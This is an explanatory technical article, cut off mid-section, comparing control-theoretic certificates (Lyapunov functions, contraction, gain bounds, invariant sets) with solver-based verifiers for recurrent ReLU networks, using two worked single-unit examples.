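# What stability, gain and invariant-set certificates can prove about recurrent neural networks, compared with solver-based verifiers

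## Recurrent networks and the two ways of proving things about them

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory between items. An early input can linger in the memory for a long time, so a proof about the network has to cover many steps, sometimes an unlimited number. Two groups of researchers write such proofs. Control theorists, who study systems with feedback, prove that a network is stable, that it amplifies its input by no more than a known factor, or that its memory never leaves a known region. Researchers in program verification give the network and a precise requirement to a solver-based verifier, a program that turns the question into constraints and looks for an input that breaks the requirement.

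### State, input and output

The memory is a vector of $n$ numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, and $n$ is the hidden dimension. At step $t$ the network mixes the previous hidden state with the new input $u_t$, and then reads an output $y_t$ off the result:

$$h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + U u_t + b), \qquad y_t = C h_t + d.$$

The left formula is the state equation and the right one is the output equation. Training fixes the matrices $W$, $U$, $C$ and the vectors $b$, $d$, which stay the same at every step. The activation function $\phi$ acts on each entry separately. A full description also needs the initial state $h_0$. Networks of this simple kind are called Elman networks (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*); the LSTM (long short-term memory) is a more elaborate recurrent network. The sequence length $T$ is the number of steps that a statement covers, with one input per step.

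The most important activation function for proofs is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. It has two straight pieces, so a solver can treat every unit as a choice between two linear cases. Curved activations are also harder in principle. Bollig presents a proof that deciding general arithmetical statements about networks with tanh, sigmoid, ReLU and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is equivalent to an open problem that Tarski posed about the exponential function.

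Control papers usually write $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, as Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) do in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their state at time $t$ therefore depends on inputs only up to time $t-1$, whereas the state in the equations above also depends on the input at time $t$. A bound copied from one convention to the other is off by one step unless its time index is shifted.

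Two single-unit networks are small enough to analyze by hand. Both start at $h_0 = 0$ and output their state, so $y_t = h_t$.

- Network A: $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + u_t)$, with inputs $|u_t| \le 1$.
- Network B: $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + u_t)$, with inputs $|u_t| \le 3$.

Network A keeps half of its state at every step. Network B is an accumulator, which keeps all of its state unless a negative input cancels it. B is the running example in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020), and its mixed inputs in the table come from that paper. The last two columns show what happens when every input takes its largest allowed value.

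| Step $t$ | Input to A | State of A | Input to B | State of B | A, all inputs 1 | B, all inputs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | 1 | 1.75 | 9 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1.875 | 12 |

In the fourth row, network A computes $0.5 \times 0.25 - 1 = -0.875$ and B computes $1 - 3 = -2$, so the ReLU sets both states to 0. Under the largest inputs, A's state approaches 2 but never reaches it, while B's grows by 3 at every step.

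For a fixed $T$ there is a way to get rid of the recurrence altogether. Unrolling copies the network once per step and wires the state of each copy into the next:

```
          u_1               u_2               u_3
           |                 |                 |
h_0 --> [copy 1] --h_1--> [copy 2] --h_2--> [copy 3]
           |                 |                 |
          y_1               y_2               y_3
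```

Unrolling a recurrent network over $T$ steps gives a feed-forward network, which takes all the inputs at once and computes its outputs in a single pass with no memory. Two steps of network A, for example, become $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1) + u_2)$. The unrolled network computes exactly what the recurrent one does for $T$ steps, but not for longer sequences. By the count of Jacoby and colleagues, unrolling adds $(T-1)\cdot n$ nodes to a network with $n$ memory units. Solver-based work relies on unrolling most heavily, but control-style methods also use it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) unrolls the network to track how a disturbance spreads over a finite number of steps.

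### Requirements, and what it means to decide them

A specification is a precise condition on the inputs together with the condition that the outputs must then meet:

$$\text{for all } u_1,\dots,u_T:\quad P(u_1,\dots,u_T) \Rightarrow R(y_1,\dots,y_T).$$

This means that whenever the inputs satisfy $P$, the outputs satisfy $R$. The property "a small change to the recording leaves the answer unchanged" fits this form well, but nobody can write such a formula for "this recording contains the word yes". For network B, a specification might require every output to stay below 16 whenever all five inputs lie between −3 and 3.

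Verifiers search for inputs that satisfy $P$ but produce outputs that violate $R$. Jacoby and colleagues write such a query as $\langle P, N, Q, T_{\max}\rangle$, where $N$ is the network, $T_{\max}$ bounds the number of steps and $Q$, the negation of $R$, describes the bad outputs. If no input sequence satisfies the query, the specification holds.

Two words describe how far one can trust the answer. A method is sound if

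$$\text{the method reports } S \text{ as proved for } N \;\Rightarrow\; S \text{ is true of } N,$$

so that a sound method never vouches for something false. It is complete if

$$S \text{ true of } N \Rightarrow \text{it reports a proof}, \qquad S \text{ false of } N \Rightarrow \text{it reports a violation},$$

given enough time, so that a complete method leaves no query open for good. Completeness is the rarer property. Marabou and α,β-CROWN, two widely used verifiers, have it for feed-forward ReLU networks.

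### Stability, gain and invariant sets

Control theory supplies a different vocabulary, in which the basic object is the run of states over time. Write $f(h,u)$ for one step of the state equation. The oldest notion applies to a network with its input switched off and with an equilibrium at zero, so $f(0,0)=0$. A Lyapunov function is a continuous function $V$ of the state that grows without limit as the state does and satisfies

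$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(h) > 0 \text{ and } V(f(h,0)) < V(h) \ \text{ for all } h \neq 0.$$

If a network has a Lyapunov function, its state converges to zero from any starting point when there is no input. For network A, $V(h) = h^2$ is a Lyapunov function because each step reduces $V$ to at most a quarter of its previous value. Network B has no Lyapunov function because a state of 1 stays at 1, whereas $V$ would have to decrease at every step from a nonzero state.

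Stability without input is of limited use for a network whose whole job is to process inputs. Feed network A a constant 1 and it settles towards 2; feed it a constant 0.5 and it settles towards 1. Revay and colleagues call Lyapunov approaches inappropriate for learning such systems, because one has to build the function around a solution that is already known, and every new input makes a new solution. Contraction avoids the difficulty by comparing two runs $a$ and $b$ that receive the same inputs:

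$$|h^a_t - h^b_t| \le K \alpha^t\, |h^a_0 - h^b_0| \quad \text{for some } K > 0 \text{ and } 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

The effect of the network's starting state fades at a known rate. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so in network A the distance between two runs with the same inputs at least halves at each step, and $K=1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ satisfy the definition. In network B, two runs that start at 0 and 1 and receive zeros stay 1 apart, so it does not satisfy the definition. The proof by Revay and colleagues uses a quadratic Lyapunov function that decreases at every step when the two runs receive the same inputs. It measures the difference between the runs, whereas the classical function measures the distance from zero.

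A network may forget its starting point and still react violently to its input. The $\ell_2$ gain measures that reaction. It is the smallest $\gamma$ for which

$$\sum_t |y_t|^2 \le \gamma^2 \sum_t |u_t|^2 \quad \text{for every input of finite energy, starting from } h_0 = 0,$$

where the energy of a sequence is the sum of its squares. The gain is thus the largest factor by which the network can amplify a signal as a whole. Give network A a single input of 1 followed by zeros, and it outputs 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, with total energy 4/3. The ratio is $\sqrt{4/3} \approx 1.15$, so the gain of A is at least that, and long runs of ones bring the ratio as close to 2 as one likes. (Computing a guaranteed upper bound takes a matrix inequality.) Network B answers the same single input with 1 for ever. Its output has infinite energy, and B has no finite gain.

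The incremental $\ell_2$ gain applies the same measure to the difference between two runs. In the definition of Revay and colleagues, $\gamma$ is a bound on it if, for any two runs and every $T$,

$$\sum_{t \le T} |y^a_t - y^b_t|^2 \le \gamma^2 \sum_{t \le T} |u^a_t - u^b_t|^2 + d,$$

where $d$ depends only on the two starting states and is zero when they are equal. A small change in the input then causes a change in the output at most $\gamma$ times as large. This is the quantity that matters for robustness to tampering, and it can behave quite differently from the plain gain. Add a constant 0.1 inside the ReLU of network A. With no input the state now settles at 0.2, so the network produces infinite output energy from nothing and its plain gain is infinite. Its incremental gain is still at most 2, because the constant cancels when one subtracts two runs.

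The last notion is the one on which the two groups meet. An invariant set is a set $S$ of states with

$$h_0 \in S, \qquad h \in S \text{ and } u \text{ allowed} \;\Rightarrow\; f(h,u) \in S.$$

An invariant set contains the initial state, and no allowed input can make the network leave it. For network A the interval $[0,2]$ qualifies, since the largest possible next state is $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$ and ReLU rules out negative values. This proves that the output never exceeds 2, for any sequence length. Network B has no bounded invariant set, because an input of 3 can always increase the state. It does satisfy the time-dependent bound $h_t \le 3t$, which also counts as an invariant if the state includes the step number.

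### Two traditions and one object

Program verification has long used the same definition under the name inductive invariant: a formula that holds when a loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves. Control theorists reached the idea by studying stability. According to *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013), Prajna and colleagues used Lyapunov's idea to separate safe states from unsafe ones with a function they called a barrier certificate. *Closure Certificates* (2023) describes such certificates, combined with automatic decision procedures, as a way to automate the search for an inductive invariant. Feed-forward networks gave researchers little reason to combine the two approaches, because they have no loop that needs an invariant and no sequence of states to stabilise, though quadratic constraints from control have produced good bounds on how sensitive such networks are.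 A recurrent network is both a loop and a feedback system. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a linear system whose output passes through ReLU units and returns as input, a form that control theory has studied for decades. Verification researchers first unrolled the loop, then looked for invariants when the unrolled networks grew too large. According to *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), Hosseini and Lomuscio added an invariant algorithm to an earlier method that could handle only bounded time.

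### What each kind of method returns

Both kinds of method run a search, but they search for opposite things, and a failed search therefore means something different in each.

A control method searches for a certificate, a mathematical object (often a matrix $P$) whose existence proves the property. Usually the researcher fixes the form of a function in advance, say a quadratic $V(h) = h^\top P h$, and a program looks for coefficients that make it work. *A Class of Control Certificates to Ensure Reach-While-Stay for Switched Systems* (2017) writes the general pattern as a formula: there exist coefficients such that, for all states, the conditions hold. If the program finds the coefficients, the property holds for every sequence length. If it finds none, the property may still hold. For example, the theorem that Vahedi Noori and colleagues use says that if a suitable $P$ exists, the network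 is stable and its gain is below $\gamma$. A stable network with gain below $\gamma$ may have no such $P$, because the quadratic form may be too narrow, and because the method replaces each ReLU by an inequality that other functions also satisfy, so a certificate has to cover all of those functions. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* makes the same point about barrier functions and adds that a looser version of one condition admits certificates that the original conditions excluded, so some earlier searches could have failed because of the method.

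The search for a finite gain also fails for network B, this time because the network has no finite gain. The search result alone does not distinguish this case from one where a finite gain exists but the search misses it.

A complete solver searches for a counterexample. For example, it can check whether network B, given five inputs between −3 and 3, can ever output 16 or more. It returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the network cannot, because the search has covered every allowed input sequence. If the threshold is 15 instead, the solver returns "satisfiable" with the inputs 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, and an engineer can run the network on them to confirm that it reaches 15. Control certificates do not provide a comparable counterexample. The solver may also run out of time, because in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of units, and every extra step of the sequence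 adds more units.

A method that uses a solver can still be incomplete. Jacoby and colleagues avoid unrolling by replacing the memory with bounds on its value and passing the simplified network to Marabou. A proof about the simplified network also holds for the real one, but a violation may not, because the bounds may allow states that the real network never reaches. Their tool finished all 2,850 test queries and proved 1,919. It left the other 931 undecided, leaving unclear whether those networks were vulnerable or the bounds were too loose.

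Completeness also depends on a limit to the sequence length. Verification is decidable for feed-forward ReLU networks, and so for recurrent ones unrolled to a fixed $T$, meaning that some algorithm always answers the question. Bollig proves that, without a limit, no algorithm can decide for every recurrent ReLU network with a sigmoid output whether some input string brings the output to one half or above. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that networks with a state of only four numbers and no input after the start can simulate any computer program, using a fixed number of network steps per program step. Each network step is itself a ReLU network of several layers. Whether such a network ever reaches a given region is undecidable.

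Despite this undecidability, a solver that checks $T = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ in turn will find any violation that exists, given unlimited time. If there is none, the solver never stops. Proving that no violation exists at any length takes an argument that covers all lengths at once, such as the interval $[0,2]$ for network A. The theorems imply that no algorithm can find such an argument for every safe network, but they leave open how often an algorithm can find one for the networks people actually train.

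## Writing the requirement and finding which kind of proof can state it

Suppose an engineer wants a recurrent network's output to "stay under control when the input is noisy". This could mean that the output never exceeds a limit, or that the output with noise stays close to the output without it. An invariant set can prove the first, but it normally describes one run at a time, so it does not compare the noisy run with the clean one. An incremental gain bound does compare them, but it gives only a loose limit on the output. The engineer therefore has to write the requirement out in full before running any method, and check which kind of proof gives a result of that form.

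### Four choices in every requirement

A complete requirement settles which inputs it covers: every sequence, every sequence whose entries lie within stated limits, or only the sequences close to one example. It concerns a single run of the network or compares two runs. It covers one fixed length $T$ or every length. Finally, it sets a condition on each step or on a total over all steps, usually the energy. Here are two requirements for network A with all four choices filled in:

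$$\text{for every } T, \text{ every } u \text{ with all } |u_t| \le 1, \text{ and every } t \le T:\quad y_t \le 2.5,$$

$$\text{for every } T \text{ and all } u^a, u^b:\quad \sum_{t\le T} |y^a_t - y^b_t|^2 \le 3^2 \sum_{t \le T} |u^a_t - u^b_t|^2.$$

The upper requirement applies to each step of a single run, for any inputs within a box. The lower one applies to a total for a pair of runs that start from the same state, for any inputs at all. Both hold for network A, but they need different proofs.

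The order of "for every" and "there is" also matters. "For every run there is a step at which the output reaches its target" allows the step to differ between runs, while "there is a step by which every run has reached its target" is stronger because it sets one deadline for all runs. The definition of contraction introduces the constants $K$ and $\alpha$ before the pairs of runs, so the same rate must hold for every pair.

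The same four choices describe what each kind of proof delivers.

| Proof | Inputs | Runs | Length | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ gain | all | one, from state 0 | every $T$ | total energy |
| Incremental $\ell_2$ gain | all | two | every $T$ | total energy of the difference |
| Contraction | all, but the same in both runs | two | every $T$ | each step, with a shrinking limit |
| Invariant set | a box or other set, the same at each step | one | every $T$ | each step |
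| Solver query | any set that the constraints can describe | one, or several with copies | fixed $T$ | each step |

An invariant set is simplest to use when the requirement is the same at every step, which Jacoby and colleagues call time-agnostic. A condition such as "the seventh input is at least 10" does not fit, because a single copy of the network does not track the step number. Adding the step number to the state fixes this, as for the bound $h_t \le 3t$ on network B.

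*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the new version of the language in which many verification tools accept their problems. Every query in that language is a question of whether some assignment of inputs satisfies all the assertions, and the assertions contain no "for every" or "there is". The output condition of a requirement must therefore be negated. For example, "all five outputs are below 16" becomes "output 1 is at least 16, or output 2 is", and so on to output 5.

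Each input in the language also has a fixed shape, given as a list of whole numbers, so one query about an unrolled network covers one sequence length. Solvers can still help with unlimited lengths by checking a single step of an induction. The language allows multiplication, so a query can include a sum of squares. However, Jacoby and colleagues allow only linear constraints, and a solver built for linear constraints cannot accept an energy condition even though the language can express it.

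### Eight requirements

The next table applies the comparison to eight common requirements. "Directly" means that the proof has the same form as the requirement. "Translated" means that a further calculation is needed to connect them, which usually weakens the guarantee. Every entry for a solver query assumes a fixed number of steps.

| Requirement | Gain | Contraction | Invariant set | Solver query |
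|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit: every output lies between $-c$ and $c$ | translated, with a limit that grows with $T$ | not alone | directly | directly |
| One-sided limit: every output is at most $c$ | only by proving the two-sided limit | not alone | directly | directly |
| Local robustness: small changes to one given input leave the answer unchanged | translated (incremental gain) | not alone | translated: the set has to follow the given run | directly |
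| Global sensitivity: a small change to any input changes the output only slightly | directly (incremental gain) | not alone | translated: a set of pairs of states | with two copies |
| Forgetting the start: runs with the same inputs approach each other | translated (incremental gain), without a rate | directly | no | with two copies |
| Recovery: the effect of a disturbance fades after it ends | translated, without a useful deadline | translated | no | with two copies |
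| "Eventually": the output reaches a target at some step | only for a target around 0 and inputs of finite energy | translated, if some run is known to reach the target | can only refute it | directly |
| "Until": one condition holds until another becomes true | no | no | can only refute it | directly |

Many of the entries for contraction are "not alone" because contraction compares runs with equal inputs, so it doesn't bound the effect of changing an input. For network A, we can derive a bound because changing the current input by $\delta$ moves the state by at most $\delta$, and each later step halves the effect. If every input changes by at most $\delta$, two runs that start in the same state therefore stay within $\delta + 0.5\delta + 0.25\delta + \dots = 2\delta$ of each other.

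Tools for recurrent networks most often take local robustness as the requirement. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) defines it for an LSTM by requiring that, for every input in the interval $[X-\epsilon, X+\epsilon]$ around the recorded sequence $X$, the predicted probability of the true class is at least as high as that of every other class. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, certify local robustness for recurrent networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid units. Both methods use the particular input and the size of the change, which a single gain figure does not include.

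An incremental gain bound implies that the network's outputs forget its initial state. If two runs receive the same inputs, the right-hand side of the definition reduces to the constant $d$, so the squared differences between their outputs have a finite sum. Revay and colleagues call this property incremental $\ell_2$ stability. The differences must then fade, but the bound does not give a rate. The matrix inequality that Revay and colleagues use is stronger than the definition requires, because it also implies contraction at some fixed rate.

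A network that is restarted often may not run long enough to forget its starting state. One example is model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans a few steps ahead using a model. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* therefore treats the starting state as one more input. It computes a single Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, from all the inputs and the starting state together to the last output. The constant does not cover earlier outputs, so bounding every output requires solving one optimization for each length up to $N$ and taking the largest result.

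Two valid proofs about recovery from a disturbance can give very different results. Suppose network A is at rest, receives a single input of 1 and then receives zeros. Its $\ell_2$ gain is 2, so its outputs have a total energy of at most 4. Each output above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that total, so fewer than 400 outputs can exceed 0.1. A contraction proof compares this run with one that stays at 0. The two states are 1 apart after the disturbance and the distance halves at every step, so exactly four outputs exceed 0.1 (1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125).

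For any disturbance within A's input limits, the invariant set gives the missing bound on the starting distance. Both runs lie in $[0,2]$ when the disturbance ends, so they are at most 2 apart then and at most 0.0625 apart five steps later.

A gain certificate can cover recovery from a bad starting state as well as sensitivity to inputs. In its simplest form, the inequality that Vahedi Noori and colleagues derive from their certificate is

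$$\varepsilon \sum_{t\le T} |x_t|^2 + \sum_{t \le T} |y_t|^2 \;\le\; V(x_0) + (\gamma^2 - \varepsilon) \sum_{t \le T} |u_t|^2 \quad \text{for every } T,$$

where $x$ is the state, $V$ is a quadratic function and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. With no input, the state has finite energy and must return to zero from any start. With a zero start, the inequality bounds the gain. Both conclusions concern networks that rest at zero, and neither includes a deadline.

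"Eventually" and "until" come from temporal logic, a notation for conditions on the order of events. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* uses "eventually" to require that a network-controlled pendulum reach a nearly upright position. With a limit of $k$ steps, the requirement becomes "the target holds at step 1, or at step 2, and so on up to $k$". This form needs no "there is a step" quantifier, and a counterexample is a run that misses the target at all $k$ steps. An invariant set can only disprove the requirement. If the set contains no target state, no run that starts in it ever reaches the target.

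### From a gain to an output limit

Network A is small enough for a direct proof of its gain. Its state satisfies $h_t \le 0.5\,h_{t-1} + |u_t|$. If $\|h\|$ denotes the square root of the total energy of a sequence, the triangle inequality gives $\|h\| \le 0.5\,\|h\| + \|u\|$, and so $\|h\| \le 2\|u\|$. Long runs of ones as input bring the ratio $\|h\|/\|u\|$ arbitrarily close to 2, so the gain is exactly 2.

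Over 100 steps with inputs between −1 and 1, the input energy is at most 100, so the output energy is at most $4 \times 100 = 400$, and no single output can exceed $\sqrt{400} = 20$. The invariant interval $[0,2]$ gives a limit of 2. Over 10,000 steps, the gain bound rises to 200 and the interval bound is still 2.

The loss occurs in the last step of the calculation, which allows for all 400 units of energy to be in one output. Dividing the energy by the number of steps instead loses nothing. It shows that the mean square of the outputs is at most 4, so their root mean square is at most 2 for a sequence of any length. A gain certificate is therefore the natural proof for a requirement about average power, such as a limit on the heating of a motor that the network drives.

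Network B has to keep all its outputs below 16 for five steps, with inputs between −3 and 3. It has no finite gain over unlimited time, but over a fixed number of steps it does. For inputs that are never negative, B's outputs are running sums, and the largest value of the ratio $\|h\|/\|u\|$ over $T$ steps is

$$\gamma_T = \frac{1}{2\sin\!\big(\pi/(4T+2)\big)},$$

which grows roughly like $(2T+1)/\pi$. Negative inputs cannot increase the ratio, because they add to the input energy and only lower the state. For five steps $\gamma_5 \approx 3.51$. The input norm is at most $\sqrt{5 \times 9} \approx 6.71$, and the product is 23.6. This bound is valid but too weak to prove a limit of 16.

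A different kind of gain succeeds. Since the requirement concerns the largest output, one can measure the output by its largest value and keep the energy measure for the input. The result is the energy-to-peak gain. B's state after five steps is at most the sum of the positive inputs, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds such a sum:

$$h_5 \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{5} \max(0,u_t) \;\le\; \sqrt{5}\,\|u\| \;\le\; \sqrt{5} \times \sqrt{45} = 15.$$

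The same argument with a smaller square root covers the earlier steps, so the requirement holds. Five inputs of 3 show that the bound is exact.

The exactness for B is partly luck, because the constant sequence that raises its last state the most among inputs of equal energy is also the worst input in the box. In network A the two worst cases differ. The worst input in the box is still constant, but the worst input for a given energy doubles at every step, since the effect of early inputs has mostly faded by the end. A's energy-to-peak gain is $\sqrt{4/3} \approx 1.155$, which gives a limit of about 11.5 for 100 steps, still far above 2.

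Measuring both the input and the output by their largest value removes the mismatch. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) defines this peak-to-peak norm for linear systems in continuous time as the largest ratio of the output's peak to the input's peak. The norm is $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$ for network A and 5 for five steps of network B.

| Gain used | A: 100 steps, inputs up to 1 | B: 5 steps, inputs up to 3 |
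|---|---|---|
| Energy to energy | 2 × 10 = 20 | 3.51 × 6.71 ≈ 23.6 |
| Energy to peak | 1.155 × 10 ≈ 11.5 | 2.236 × 6.71 ≈ 15 |
| Peak to peak | 2 × 1 = 2 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Largest output that can occur | just under 2 | 15 |

A gain therefore has to use the same measure of input size and the same measure of output size as the requirement. "Each input is at most 1" and "each output is at most 2" both limit peak values, so an energy gain matches neither.

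Control papers still compute energy gains most often because the usual condition for an energy gain is linear in its unknowns, so a standard program can search for all of them at once. The condition for the peak-to-peak norm in *LMI Properties* multiplies the unknown matrix $P$ by an unknown number $\lambda$, so one has to fix $\lambda$, solve, and try again with another value. That condition is also only sufficient, so the result may be larger than the true norm.

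### From an incremental gain to a robustness margin

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. For a given input, let $m$ be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If the highest score falls by $a$ and the runner-up rises by $b$, the gap shrinks by $a+b$, which is at most $\sqrt2\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The classifier's answer therefore stays the same if the vector of scores moves by less than $m/\sqrt2$ in Euclidean distance.

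*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) divides this radius by a feed-forward network's Lipschitz constant to get the distance the input can safely move. An incremental gain is a Lipschitz constant for the map from input sequences to output sequences, so the same division works for a recurrent network if the two runs being compared start in the same state.

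Take a network that reads 40 numbers per step for 20 steps, and let every number change by up to 0.01. There are 800 numbers, so the change has a total size of at most

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{800} \approx 0.283.$$

With an incremental gain of $\gamma$, the outputs of all steps together move by at most $0.283\,\gamma$, and the scores at the last step cannot move further than that. The answer is safe if $0.283\,\gamma < m/\sqrt2$, which rearranges to

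$$\gamma < 2.5\,m.$$

For example, an input with a margin of 1.2 needs a gain below 3. If the best available gain bound is 5, it can't show whether changes of 0.01 per number are safe, but it still guarantees safety for a total change of up to $1.2/(5\sqrt2) \approx 0.17$, or about 0.006 per number.

The number of inputs enters through a square root, as the number of steps did for network A. With 2,000 steps instead of 20, the total change is ten times as large and the gain has to be below $0.25\,m$. Much of this strictness comes from the shape of the region. In the 20-step case, the box allows each of the 800 numbers to move by 0.01, but the gain bound has to cover every change of total size 0.283. That includes moving a single number by 0.283, which is 28 times what the requirement allows.

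Two refinements recover part of the loss. If the classifier reads only its last output, a Lipschitz constant from the input sequence to that output can replace the incremental gain, and it is never larger. For network A the Lipschitz constant is 1.155 and the incremental gain is 2. A classifier with those constants would need a margin above 0.46 using the Lipschitz constant, compared with 0.8 using the gain. One can also certify the difference between two scores as a single output. This removes the factor $\sqrt2$ but takes a separate certificate for every pair of classes, or 45 for ten classes.

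### What a gain bound cannot use

The definition of incremental gain uses one number $\gamma$ for every pair of input sequences, so knowing which input the requirement is about does not improve the bound. If network A receives the sequence −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and each entry can change by up to 0.1, the state stays at 0 and the output does not change. Around the sequence 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, the same changes can move the last output by up to $0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.175$. The incremental gain gives a bound of $2 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt3 \approx 0.35$ in both cases, while a solver would find the exact values, 0 and 0.175.

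Researchers have built gains that apply only within a region. Hashemi and colleagues bound the value that enters each unit when the network's inputs lie in a given box. A ReLU unit that receives only negative values within that box has a slope of 0, and one that receives only positive values has a slope of 1. The matrix inequality then has to allow for both slopes only at the remaining units. This method gives network A the correct local constant of 0 around the inputs −0.5, −0.5, −0.5.

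The benefit depends on how much the region rules out. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification* used the same idea on 100 recurrent tanh networks that predicted water levels in three connected tanks, with all inputs limited to the range from −1 to 1. The bound fell by only 1.1% on average. Tanh is steepest near zero, which is within the range, so the limits did not exclude the most sensitive inputs. The paper concluded that so small an improvement did not justify giving up a bound that holds for all inputs. A narrow box around one example should help more, although the bounds on each unit widen with each time step.

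Another variant considers only nonnegative inputs. *$l_2$ Induced Norm Analysis of Discrete-Time LTI Systems for Nonnegative Input Signals* (2020) studies the gain of linear systems under this restriction and applies it to the stability of recurrent networks, where the ReLU units feed back only nonnegative signals. For example, if a linear system's output is $u_t - u_{t-1}$, an alternating input 1, −1, 1, −1 produces outputs of size 2 and the gain is 2. When the input cannot be negative, $(u_t - u_{t-1})^2$ is at most $u_t^2 + u_{t-1}^2$, and the gain falls to $\sqrt2$.

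A gain bound cannot prove a one-sided limit, for a more basic reason. A second network, identical to network A except that its output is $-h_t$, also has a gain of 2, because squaring removes the sign. Network A violates the requirement "every output is at most 0.5" because its output can approach 2, but the second network meets it because its output never exceeds 0. The gain alone therefore cannot show whether a network meets the requirement. An invariant set can prove that the second network does, since the interval $[0,2]$ for the state puts its output between −2 and 0.

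The certificates behind the gain also cannot detect a change of sign. Vahedi Noori and colleagues refer to a set of quadratic constraints that describes ReLU as tightly as such constraints can, "up to the sign invariance inherent in quadratic forms". A quadratic expression without linear terms has the same value when all its variables change sign. Any such constraint that holds for $\max(0,x)$ therefore also holds for $\min(0,x)$, and a certificate built from these constraints covers both functions. With $\min(0,x)$ in place of ReLU, the state of network A can approach −2, so the certificate cannot show that the state of the real network A is never negative, although this is obvious from the definition of ReLU.

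Hashemi and colleagues can also certify one-sided Lipschitz continuity, which limits how far the output moves in the direction the input moved. This limit still applies to a comparison between two inputs, not to the output itself.

### Two runs in one solver query

Global sensitivity and forgetting both compare two runs, but a solver query with one copy of the network describes only one. Self-composition, a technique from program verification, solves this by placing two copies of the network side by side, each with its own inputs, and treating them as a single larger network, so a counterexample is a pair of runs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) describes the construction as simply duplicating the network's graph.

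Declaring a second copy of the network takes one extra line in VNN-LIB 2.0. The following query, on network A unrolled over three steps, looks for two input sequences that differ by at most 0.1 at every step and whose last outputs differ by at least 0.2. It omits the version line and the assertions for the other two steps, which have the same form.

```
(declare-network run_a
  (declare-input  U real [3])
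  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(declare-network run_b
  (equal-to run_a)
  (declare-input  V real [3])
  (declare-output Z real [3]))

(assert (and (<= -1.0 U[0]) (<= U[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 V[0]) (<= V[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -0.1 (- U[0] V[0])) (<= (- U[0] V[0]) 0.1)))
(assert (>= (- Y[2] Z[2]) 0.2))
```

The last line tests only whether run a ends above run b, which is enough because swapping the two runs covers the opposite case. The query has no solution, because the outputs can differ by at most 0.175 after three steps. With 0.17 in place of 0.2 it has one, since the inputs 1, 1, 1 give a last output of 1.75 and the inputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 give 1.575. The word `real` allows the solver to treat the network as a function of exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds its numbers, and Roy and colleagues introduced the explicit type so that whoever writes the query knowingly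 accepts the possible error.

An incremental gain of 2 would give a bound of 0.35 for the same three steps, but it would also cover sequences of every other length. In this small case, an invariant set of pairs combines the advantages. If two states differ by at most 0.2 and the next inputs differ by at most 0.1, the next states differ by at most $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2$. The set of all pairs within 0.2 of each other is therefore invariant, and the limit holds for every $T$.

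VNN-LIB 1.0, the older version of the language, assumed a single network, so users who wanted to compare two runs had to merge the copies into one network file. The solver then had no indication that the two halves were identical. With the `equal-to` line, a solver can reuse what it has deduced about one copy for the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to improve efficiency drastically. Two copies still double the number of units, and therefore the exponent in the worst-case running time. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that the verifiers of 2017 could not handle global robustness, but that more recent methods have shown it to be feasible. It tentatively suggests that this is because trained networks use only a small part of the combinations of active and inactive units that they could produce.

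A global robustness requirement for a classifier must exempt inputs near the border between two classes, for instance by covering only those whose margin exceeds some $m$. Without the exemption, any two inputs within $\delta$ of each other would have to receive the same class, which almost no useful classifier satisfies. If the scores vary continuously and the network ever gives two different answers on a connected set of inputs, some input lies on the border, and arbitrarily small changes can push it to either side. An incremental gain bound $\gamma$ proves the requirement with the exemption for every sequence length, because a change of total size $\delta$ cannot alter the class of any input whose margin is greater than $\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\delta$.

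## Computing a stability or gain certificate

A triangle inequality gave network A's gain in one line, because each step halves the state. With several units the same argument often fails on networks that are stable. Revay and Manchester (2019), in *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a two-unit example whose recurrent matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

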